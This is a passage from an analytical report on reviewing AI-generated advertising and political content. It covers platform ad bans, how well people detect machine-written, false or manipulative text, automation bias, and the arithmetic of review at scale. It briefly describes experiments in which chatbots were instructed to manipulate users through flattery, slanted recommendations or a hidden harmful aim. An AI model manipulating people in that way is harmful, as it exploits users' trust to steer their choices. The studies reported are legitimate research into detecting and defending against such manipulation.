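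Classifying advertisements correctly did not always stop a campaign either. Alliance4Europe examined a Facebook page that ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos. Meta identified all 121 as political and removed advertisements individually, often quickly. But its system apparently did not link them to each other, and the campaign remained visible almost continuously for 50 days.

In Cyprus, checking the advertiser worked better than checking the advertisement. Meta asked buyers whether their advertisement was political but did not check whether they were candidates, and one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Google verified its advertisers' identities, and the auditors found only one advertiser that had broken Google's ban, with 15 advertisements. An identity check is presumably less useful when the advertiser is not a candidate or party. In Hungary, Google left up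 all 15 advertisements that the auditors reported, although Meta had already removed nearly identical material.

The platforms could have found many of these advertisements themselves. Two researchers each spent about a month on the Cypriot audit. Within 30 hours of the researchers' meeting with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared, and TikTok removed 631 advertisements within five days of a similar meeting. The problem continued in Ireland, where The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (September 2026) reported that Meta was rejecting prohibited advertisements when it became aware of them.

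Even a perfectly enforced advertising ban would not affect most of the influence operations described earlier, because they relied mainly on ordinary posts and articles, and Meta still allows people and candidates to post about politics.

### The cost to lawful speech

When Microsoft's software blocked an accurate advertisement, the system could usually show another one for the same page. If a platform blocks what a newspaper or campaign group wants to publish, the publisher has no such substitute.

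The propaganda classifier used by Jose and colleagues shows how often a filter might flag legitimate text. It flagged 14.4% of the articles that Llama wrote when asked for neutral text, and 24.5% of Mistral's. Some of these may have been slanted, but the researchers treated them all as errors. Suppose a platform used the classifier on 1,000 articles, of which 50 were propaganda. At a false alarm rate of 14.4%, it would wrongly flag about 137 of the other 950. Even if it caught all 50, nearly three-quarters of the flagged articles would be legitimate.

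Their separate detector for individual techniques made similar mistakes. It flagged a sentence about sugar prices "languishing" as loaded language, and treated a prayer for a state hit by an earthquake as an appeal to patriotism. Software that judges one sentence at a time can recognise emotive words but often cannot tell why the writer used them.

*Mapping Compliance* (2025), a study of EU rules on political content, examines how many errors of each kind regulators should accept when platforms identify political advertising. Under a total ban, however, a platform blocks lawful speech even when it makes no errors. For example, it would be correct under its own rule to reject an honest advertisement for a candidate's public meeting, because the advertisement is political. Meta's ban also covers advertisements about social issues, so it affects organisations that are not running for office.

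Blocking a topic most affects the advertisers who obey the rules. Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, studied the September 2026 election in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. In *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), it reports that the parties' digital advertising had effectively fallen to zero. A few hundred advertisements that mentioned parties got through, but they reached few people and hardly any came from official campaigns.

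Who Targets Me argues that parties in the political centre lost the most. Before the 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. These figures show which parties had relied on advertising, but not that losing it changed any votes. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), an opinion article by a researcher who tracks political advertising, notes that studies have found such advertising has relatively small effects. The researcher is more concerned about local candidates and small parties, such as those representing pensioners, which used targeted advertisements to reach their supporters cheaply, and also criticises Google for deleting seven years of EU political advertising records that had let outsiders see who paid for what.

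Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, writes that election campaigns in eastern Germany seem to have become more varied without paid advertising. But he adds that they now depend more on the algorithms that select which posts people see, and that these algorithms reward populism.

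## What a human reviewer can and cannot detect

When software blocks honest articles or lets false claims through, companies usually turn to a person for the harder decisions. That person may have to judge whether a text is machine-written, false or manipulative, which are separate questions. A machine-written description of a kettle can be accurate, a description written by a person can be a lie, and a charity's appeal can manipulate its readers without saying anything false.

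Recognising machine writing helps a moderator of customer reviews, or a newspaper editor who receives an article from a stranger, because generated text may mean that the customer or journalist does not exist. It does not help a company's annotators, who already know that a model wrote the text.

### Recognising machine-written text

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people can tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more. Drawing on an analysis of real reviews, they told the model to vary the length, use a casual tone and include about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They then asked 288 British adults to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and mark each review as real or fake.

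Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. They flagged 35.8% of the generated reviews and 34.2% of the real ones as generated. Their average confidence was 67%, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the others.

Participants distrusted enthusiasm, so they tended to reject genuine reviews with high ratings and accept AI-generated complaints. A shop whose moderators did the same could remove honest praise and leave up a competitor's fake criticism.

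Seven language models did no better on the same 50 reviews. Their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%, and on average they caught 9% of the generated reviews, because most models judged nearly every review to be real. The o1 model identified about 1% of the reviews it had generated. All seven models date from early 2025 or earlier and had no special training for the task. Meng and colleagues also treated every Amazon review as genuine, although people may have made some of them up.

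Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found almost the opposite with articles. They collected 150 non-fiction articles from American publications and had models write 150 more with the same titles. Five freelancers who often used language models for writing or editing then judged all 300. In the first batch of 60, they caught 92.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Four people who did not use such models for writing caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, even though some of the generated ones had been rewritten to disguise their origin.

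Differences in text length and reading time could explain the gap between the studies. The articles ran to as many as 1,000 words, while the real product reviews averaged 36 words and the generated ones 66. The experienced readers relied on words the models use often, such as "testament" and "crucial", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. A short review has little room for any of these. Participants were also expected to spend less time on each review than on each article. Meng and colleagues told participants that 50 reviews should take about ten minutes, or 12 seconds each. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article and estimated the hourly pay at $15 to $30, which implies four to eight minutes per article, including the time to write an explanation.

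Experience with generated text clearly helped readers identify the generated articles. It did not predict accuracy on the product reviews, but probably few of those participants had worked with generated text as much as the freelancers had. The instructions to include mistakes may have made the product reviews harder to judge, though most of the experienced readers could still recognize disguised text. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

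The success with articles also has limits. One of the five readers caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those written to sound human. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary typical of AI, did worse with articles by Anthropic's Claude, missing 20% of them and wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones. A reviewer's knowledge of one model's habits may therefore be less useful when operators switch models. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which experts scored only slightly above chance on professional-level text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people were good at spotting machine-written survey answers, probably because the respondents had not tried to disguise them.

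### Recognising false claims

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked each of 504 participants to read short news items and use one slider to judge whether a person or a machine had written each item and another to judge whether it was real or fake. The results for machine-written items show that the two judgements can diverge considerably.

| Machine-written items | Recognised as machine-written | Correctly judged real or fake |
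|---|---|---|
| Real news | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Fake news | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants caught about three-quarters of the fake items but also called about a third of the real ones fake. At these rates, a reviewer who read 1,000 texts, 50 of them false, would stop about 38 of the false ones and about 325 true ones. No publisher could reject that many true texts for long, and a reviewer under pressure to reject fewer would also miss more of the false ones.

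These participants had to judge items largely by whether they sounded plausible. That is a poor test of an advertisement, because the silicone in the watch case pitch and the free shipping for pianos both sounded reasonable but were invented.

### Recognising manipulation

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 Americans use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. Ten of its 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate the user. For example, the chatbot flattered the user, or praised one hotel at length and gave a single plain sentence to a cheaper one with better ratings. Participants could flag any message by clicking an icon, but four in five flagged none of the manipulative replies. The typical participant flagged none even in the groups that had read a briefing on the techniques beforehand.

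Two of the researchers did far better. To check that the chatbot had followed its instructions, they each read 150 of its replies, using written definitions and not knowing which replies were meant to be manipulative. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies that were meant to be manipulative (88%) and in only 2 of the other 99. Their figures imply that rejecting any reply that either of them found manipulative would have caught 50 of the 51 and wrongly stopped 4 of the 99.

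Those are nearly ideal conditions. The researchers had designed the experiment, they had nothing else to do while reading, and a third of the replies contained what they were looking for. The techniques were also fairly blatant. Both readers identified all 12 replies that encouraged something harmful, but when the chatbot introduced a topic the user had not raised, one reader identified only five of the eight cases and the other seven. The participants were trying to plan a holiday. The comparison suggests that people can recognise many manipulative techniques if they have definitions and look for nothing else, but hardly notice them while doing something else.

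Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped participants identify it. The training helped them tell true items from false ones only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

### Automation bias

The rates above come from people judging text without seeing a machine's assessment. On the job, a reviewer may see that a filter has passed the text, or may ask a chatbot whether a claim is correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error, which are errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who approves a false health claim because a filter failed to flag it makes an error of omission.

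*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an influential 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. They read case files either with or without a computer's risk score. The score pulled their judgements towards the computer's, so they were no longer an independent check on it, even though they still made the final decision. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

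Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the same problem with language models. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. Each participant had either a helpful model, which argued for the correct answer in the early conversations, or an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the model, following the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unhelpful model 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

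The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier test had answered only 47% correctly, so some deference was reasonable. But reviewers of advertising often work without feedback too. If they approve a false claim, the buyer who discovers it complains to the shop, and the reviewer may never hear about it. An unsure reviewer might ask a colleague, but is less likely to do so with a machine's advice on the screen. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to admit uncertainty even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

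### Loss of vigilance

Research on vigilance began in 1943, when Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were failing to notice German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. His best-known experiment, published in 1948, used a blank clock face with a pointer that moved in small, regular steps. People watched it for two hours and had to respond whenever the pointer made a double step. Their attention declined after half an hour, according to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*.

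Psychologists still disagree about why people catch less as they tire. A tired reviewer may no longer notice a false claim, or may notice it but want stronger evidence before objecting. Either would lower the catch rate, so *Beyond detection rate* argues for measuring false alarms as well. If catches and false alarms fall together, the reviewer may simply have become more reluctant to object. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, describes more than ten early studies that found no loss in people's ability to tell a signal from its background, and several others that found one. The cause matters because clearer instructions might help a reluctant reviewer but would do little for one who no longer notices the false claim.

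Two studies of generated text leave it unclear whether people get worse at detecting fake news as they judge more items. *Interrupting the Chain* reported that detection of fake news fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. But the study collected fewer than five judgements per participant on average, so most people never reached the later items, and those who did may have differed from those who stopped. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) used the same website and reported that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, as people increasingly answered "fake". This is hard to reconcile with the drop in detection in *Interrupting the Chain*, because people who call more items fake should catch more fake news.

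Meng and colleagues found that participants sped up over the 50 product reviews, while their accuracy did not decline but rose slightly before levelling off close to chance. However, ten minutes is a short test of endurance compared with the hours that people who review advertisements for a living work.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which is called the prevalence effect. In the classic experiment, participants searched simulated baggage for dangerous objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they missed four times as large a proportion of the objects when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes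 most such misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Half of the product reviews and half of the articles in the detection experiments were machine-written, but only about 5% of the advertisements that annotators checked at Amazon were bad. Reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of bad texts at work than in those experiments, although the prevalence experiments mostly used images, and text may differ.

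Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Combining the answers of up to seven students by majority vote raised the miss rate.

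The reason is simple arithmetic. If one reviewer has a probability *p* of catching a bad text, and three reviewers decide independently, the probability that at least two of them catch it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three reviewers work independently and each has the same chance of catching a bad advertisement. If that chance is below one half, a majority vote among them catches fewer bad advertisements than a single reviewer would. By the estimate given earlier, the Amazon annotators caught roughly 40% of bad advertisements, so a majority vote among three of them would catch only about 35%. If one objection were enough to reject an advertisement, the three would catch about 78%, but the false alarm rate would rise from about 0.85% to about 2.5%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the improvement would be smaller, but the rule for combining their decisions still matters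 as much as the number of reviewers.

### Persuasive text can persuade its reviewer

A reviewer reads the same text that is meant to influence the public. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Independent judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions in the posts, and a survey afterwards showed that the writers' own opinions had shifted too.

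An editor who revises generated text is in a similar position to these writers. The effect may be smaller for someone who only reads and approves the text, because they are less involved. It probably does little harm when the text advertises kettles. The risk is greater for political or medical text, because a reviewer who has come to share its conclusion has less reason to check the evidence.

Recognising a technique does not always protect people from it. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories and feelings more often than any other technique, though still only 14% of the time. They followed 73.3% of the suggestions that accompanied these claims. A warning that appeared during the conversation cut the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, even though they did not flag significantly more messages.

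A fuller explanation may help more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, software named each manipulative technique, highlighted the words involved and explained what the chatbot stood to gain. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without this help. A plain warning that the chatbot was manipulative might have achieved part of this benefit, so the comparison does not show how much came from the detailed explanations.

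### When people and AI review together

Many companies give reviewers a machine's assessment, hoping the two will catch more together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

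The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In both of the tasks described below, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could identify birds apparently also knew when to ignore the AI. People who could not recognise fake hotel reviews had no good way to tell when the AI was wrong, and sometimes overruled it when it was right. Across the whole analysis, people working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

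Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The second figure comes only from the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But a well-known medical experiment, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found the same pattern. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

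The 2024 analysis does not justify removing reviewers, because it mostly covers one way of using them. In more than 95% of its arrangements, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. A company can instead reject a text if either the software or the reviewer objects, which catches at least as many bad texts as either would alone but raises more false alarms. It can also divide the work, for example by having software compare prices and delivery terms with the seller's page while a person looks for undue pressure. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although the analysis cannot show that the division caused them.

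### What improves review

More time probably helps reviewers when they have something to examine, but not when they are judging a short product review with no reliable clues in it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, judgements of truth that took longer than 34 seconds were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. The researchers did not assign people to be slow or fast, so the slower participants may simply have been more careful. In the product review study, people who took longer were no more accurate.

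How much training helps depends on the skill it teaches. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people trained to recognise text from GPT-3 reached only about 55% accuracy. The freelancers in the article study had no formal training but a lot of practice. Teaching people common misinformation techniques has had better results. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes a game called *Bad News*, which made people better at detecting misinformation in all four European countries where researchers tested it.

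For rare faults, practice with feedback looks more promising than instructions to pay attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It gave participants short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback on whether they had been right.

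Epping and colleagues tried a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, gave people feedback on those, and made either 20% or 50% of them cancerous. People missed fewer cancerous cells when the share was 50%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, because a reviewer who thinks an image is probably harmless can still record a 30% chance of cancer. An advertising company could use both methods by planting known bad advertisements among the texts and asking reviewers how likely each text is to mislead.

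A checklist can help reviewers notice faults they would otherwise overlook. The two researchers who found 88% of the manipulative replies worked from written definitions, although their expertise may have mattered more than the definitions. Format also matters. When Smith and colleagues tested their software with 12 people, the participants rarely used a side panel that listed every technique detected so far, and some found it overwhelming. They paid more attention to short labels attached to the messages.

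To check factual claims, reviewers mainly need access to the evidence. A reviewer who can see the seller's delivery terms can check a claim of free shipping in seconds. Sources also make automation bias easier to resist. According to *Trusting the Tool*, a machine's explanations can increase people's reliance on it, but they reduce excessive reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task alone. Unlike a bare approval, a filter's report of "no mention of free shipping on the seller's page", with a link to the page, gives the reviewer something to check.

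Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk in which three methods of making people think harder failed to reduce the AI's influence. In their own experiment, requiring a written response to each warning worked no better than a warning people could dismiss, though people wrote that response after the chatbot had presented its argument. Collecting the reviewer's answer first also lets a company learn what its reviewers catch without help, which it cannot work out from decisions they made after seeing the filter's verdict.

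## Why checking texts one by one fails at scale

Better working conditions can help reviewers catch a larger share of misleading texts, but the number that reach the public also depends on how many texts there are. A shop that publishes 200 product descriptions a year can have an employee check each one against the manufacturer's data. Advertising platforms handle many millions of texts. Even if a careful person read them all, some harms would not show up in any single text.

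### How much there is to read

Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that advertisers had used the Gemini model to create nearly 70 million "creative assets" through text customization in the last three months of 2025, or about 760,000 a day. AI Max, one of the two products in this count, had 500,000 advertisers by mid-2026, according to The Decoder (2026).

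Google's software combines several assets, such as headlines and descriptions, into one advertisement. If an advertiser has 15 headlines and four descriptions, and each advertisement shows three headlines and two descriptions, there are 2,730 possible combinations. A person can read the 19 assets in a few minutes but will never see most of the combinations. "Sofas from £99" and "Free delivery" may both be true, but together they mislead if free delivery starts at £500.

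In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), executives said that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for creating advertisements. The tools had 4 million users at the end of 2024, according to PPC Land (2026). Some of these tools make images, so the number who generate text is smaller. Meta counts users instead of texts, but if 9 million businesses each produced only one text a month, the total would be 108 million a year.

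Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025 and restricted another 4.8 billion, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report* (2026). The number removed was 5.1 billion in 2024 and 5.5 billion in 2023, according to PPC Land (2026). The rise could reflect more bad advertisements, better detection or both. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* (2026) mentions evidence for each explanation: fraudsters now use generative AI to produce advertisements in bulk, and Google's software analysed most new responsive search advertisements (which Google assembles from components) as soon as advertisers created them.

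Most of these removals had little to do with misleading wording. Misrepresentation, the closest category in Google's report, accounts for about 421 million, or 5% of the total. Reading all 8.3 billion ads once, at 30 seconds each, would take about 69 million hours, or a year's work for more than 38,000 people, so review at this scale requires software.

According to one line in the report, Google blocked over 99% of the advertisements that violated its policies before they ran. A fuller sentence elsewhere in the report supports only a narrower claim, that Google stopped over 99% of the advertisements it blocked or removed before anyone saw them. This figure is not a catch rate, because it leaves out every bad advertisement that Google never noticed. If Google had missed 2 billion bad advertisements, its true catch rate would have been about 81%, but the reported figure would still have been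 over 99%.

### How many people do the reading

EU law requires large platforms to report on their moderation staff. According to the European Commission, the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026. Their figures cover all kinds of content, not only advertisements.

According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. They were involved in the remaining removals, roughly 6 million, or about 13 per moderator per working day. Their workload must be larger than that, because they also review uploads they keep. TikTok reported 189 million users in the EU, or about 50,000 per moderator.

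Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to another article by Social Media Today (2026). This means that human review is a shrinking part of what these companies do. It does not prove that moderation got worse, since software may have taken over the easy cases.

TikTok also reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today (2026). Software made about 105 million removals in that period, so even a 2.4% error rate would mean about 2.5 million mistaken removals. Like Google's 99%, the percentage does not measure how much bad content the software left up.

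All of these numbers may be unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first common-format reports of eight social media platforms with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The platforms had sent the database about 630 million decisions for the second half of 2025, or 3.4 million a day. All eight had data quality problems. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days and then took a median of 31 days to report a decision. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that Facebook, Instagram and X described much of their moderation as fully automated in their own reports but not in the database. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how often a person was involved, even in decisions that a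 company included in both its report and the database.

### A million texts at 30 seconds each

In a hypothetical case, a company generates a million advertising texts, of which 3%, or 30,000, are misleading. Its reviewers read every text and catch 80% of the misleading ones, twice the rate implied by Amazon's figures. They stop 24,000 and approve the other 6,000. At 30 seconds per text, the review takes about 8,300 hours, which is more than four and a half years of work for one full-time reader, or a single working day for over a thousand readers.

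Wages are not the main obstacle for a rich company. At an assumed cost of $20 an hour, reading the million texts would cost about $167,000. Reading Google's 70 million assets at the same speed would cost just under $12 million, in a quarter when its search business had revenue of $63.1 billion. Spending five minutes on each asset, enough time to look at the seller's page, would raise the cost to about $117 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. A company that says it cannot afford to have people review its advertisements should have to show its own calculation.

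There are too many ordinary posts for people to check each one. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Reviewing even 100 billion pieces in that time, at 30 seconds each, would take almost 2 million full-time reviewers. Software does process posts on this scale. Meta announced in July 2026 that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and its short videos, and that systems enforcing its content policies can use the results.

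Money also does not remove the 6,000 misleading texts that pass. Their share of everything approved is

share of approved texts that are bad = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here *p* is the prevalence (the share of generated texts that are bad), *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. The top of the fraction is the bad texts that reviewers approve, and the bottom adds the good texts they approve. If the reviewers in the example wrongly stop 2% of acceptable texts, they reject 19,400 good texts and approve 956,600 texts in all, of which 6,000, or 0.63%, are bad. The table shows how this share changes with the quality of the generator and the reviewers when the false alarm rate stays at 2%.

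| Share of generated texts that are bad | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| 3% | 1.86% | 0.63% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 6.37% | 2.22% | 0.56% |

The public sees almost the same share of bad text when excellent reviewers check a poor generator (0.56%) as when poor reviewers check a good one (0.61%). A claim that people check the text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it was bad before review.

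People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Suppose better training halves the share of misleading texts from 3% to 1.5%, and the catch rate then falls from 80% to 60%. In a million texts, reviewers would miss 40% of the 15,000 misleading ones, or 6,000, the same number as before. The drop in the catch rate is invented, and a real one might be smaller, but a company that improves its generator should not assume that its reviewers' old catch rate still applies.

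Higher volume also directly increases the number of misleading texts that reviewers miss. If cheap generation leads the company to produce ten million texts instead of one million, reviewers who catch the same share will let through 60,000 misleading texts instead of 6,000. To keep the number at 6,000, they would have to catch 98% of the misleading texts while reading ten times as much.

### What a sample can find

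An audit by sample avoids most of this work by giving up on individual texts. If *p* is again the share of bad texts, the chance that a random sample of *n* texts contains at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The expression in brackets is the chance that one text is acceptable. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* texts are, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is not. The results below are for a sample of 400, the size Baidu used before its launch.

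| Share of texts that are bad | Bad texts in a million | Chance that 400 texts include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4% |

A sample of 400 texts is very likely to expose a common fault but likely to miss a rare one. An auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including a fault that affects one text in a thousand. At 30 seconds per text, reading that sample takes 25 hours, compared with 8,300 hours to read everything.

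The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a bad text, not the chance that the auditor recognises it. If auditors catch only 40% of the bad texts they read, the formula should use 0.4*p* in place of *p*. The 98% then falls to 80%, and the 33% to 15%. Auditors read fewer texts than ordinary reviewers, so they can spend longer on each one and look up the evidence.

A random sample can also miss a fault confined to a small group of texts. If 2,000 of the million texts advertise a slimming pill, and all of them promise a result the maker cannot support, a sample of 400 has a 45% chance of including none of them. Auditors could then report excellent quality even though every advertisement for the pill was deceptive.

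In the original example, 30,000 of a million texts are misleading, so a sample of 400 would contain about 12. From that sample, the company could estimate that roughly 1.7% to 5.2% of its output was misleading. That is precise enough to distinguish a 3% rate from a 10% rate, and to justify changing or withdrawing the model. But removing those 12 texts would leave about 29,988 misleading ones in circulation.

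### Choosing the winners after review

Reviewers usually read texts before anyone knows which ones will succeed. The advertiser or the platform then compares the approved variants and shows the best performers more often. If misleading variants attract more clicks, people will see more of the ones that reviewers missed.

Choosing among approved texts by clicks can greatly increase the share of published advertisements that are misleading. In the million-text example, 0.63% of approved texts were misleading. Suppose each advertiser takes 20 approved variants of one advertisement and keeps the one that draws the most clicks. By the formula used for samples, the chance that the 20 include at least one misleading variant is about 12%. If misleading variants always draw more clicks than honest ones, about 12% of these advertisers will end up showing a misleading text. With five variants each,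 the figure is about 3%. If misleading variants have no advantage, the share of advertisers showing one stays at 0.63% however many variants each tries.

Real markets presumably fall between these extremes. No published test has tracked whether the bad texts that reviewers approve by mistake are chosen as the final advertisement, but there is reason to expect these texts to have some advantage. In Baidu's *RELATE* experiments, adding a reward for conversions raised predicted conversions and lowered the quality score. The mistakes are also unlikely to be a random selection of bad texts, because reviewers stop clumsy exaggerations and approve claims that sound plausible, and those claims probably sound plausible to buyers too.

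An ad that performs well can then influence what the software writes next. Meta has introduced a tool that helps advertisers use performance data to decide what to create next. In the later system described in *Interactor*, Baidu retrains a click-prediction model every day on the previous day's results, while its human graders examine samples once a month. A misleading phrase that did well on Monday could therefore raise the predicted value of similar phrases on Tuesday, weeks before a grader might come across one. Baidu's separate reward for faithfulness counteracts this, but only for claims that its automated checker can recognise.

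Showing the winning variants to more people also weakens an audit that gives every text the same weight. A text that a million people saw counts the same as a failed variant that ten people saw. Sampling from the times texts are shown, instead of from the texts themselves, would correct this and would measure how often people see a misleading advertisement rather than how often the software writes one.

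### True statements that mislead

Reviewers who catch every faulty text can still approve a misleading campaign, because each text in it may have no fault on its own. An alarm company could have a model write 300 posts, each describing a real burglary in the same city, during a year in which burglaries fell. A fact-checker would be right to approve every post, but people who saw many of them would still come to believe in a crime wave.

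The best measurement of how much harm accurate content can do comes from human-written stories about vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, *Science*, 2024) compared two kinds of stories from early 2021. Fact-checkers working with Facebook had flagged the first kind as false. The second kind was not flagged but still raised doubts about COVID-19 vaccines, often by reporting a rare death after vaccination.

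The researchers could not experiment on Facebook itself, so they estimated the effect in steps. They first showed vaccine stories to a total of 18,725 people in survey experiments and measured whether these people then intended to be vaccinated. The effect depended mainly on how strongly a story suggested that vaccines were harmful, not on whether it was true. They then used ratings from members of the public and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook. Finally, they combined each link's predicted effect with the number of American users who had seen it.

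Flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged ones, but few people saw them. They had about 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of the vaccine links. A single unflagged *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination reached nearly 55 million people. In total, the unflagged sceptical stories lowered predicted vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for the flagged ones.

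These figures are predictions about intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine, and they depend on a story affecting a Facebook user much as it affects a survey participant. Some unflagged stories may also be false, since fact-checkers cannot read everything. The newspaper was not necessarily manipulating anyone, because the death was news. But the 46-fold difference is large enough that fairly serious errors would not reverse it. Blocking every flagged falsehood before anyone saw it would have prevented only about 2% of the estimated damage.

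Text generators make this kind of influence easier to organise because they can find and rewrite accurate reports as readily as they invent stories. DC Weekly did something similar when it added a political slant to neutral news. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that even rational persuasion can cause harm when the audience lacks an important fact. For example, someone might be persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A reviewer checking the recommendation would confirm that the meal was nutritious but could miss the allergy.

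A reviewer could ask what impression each text leaves and which facts it omits. That would catch some misleading advertisements, such as the air purifier advertisement that reports the best of five tests, if the reviewer had all five results. It would miss the burglary posts, because each gives a fair impression of one burglary. The false impression comes from the number of posts and from what the company leaves out of the whole series.

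### Different messages for different people

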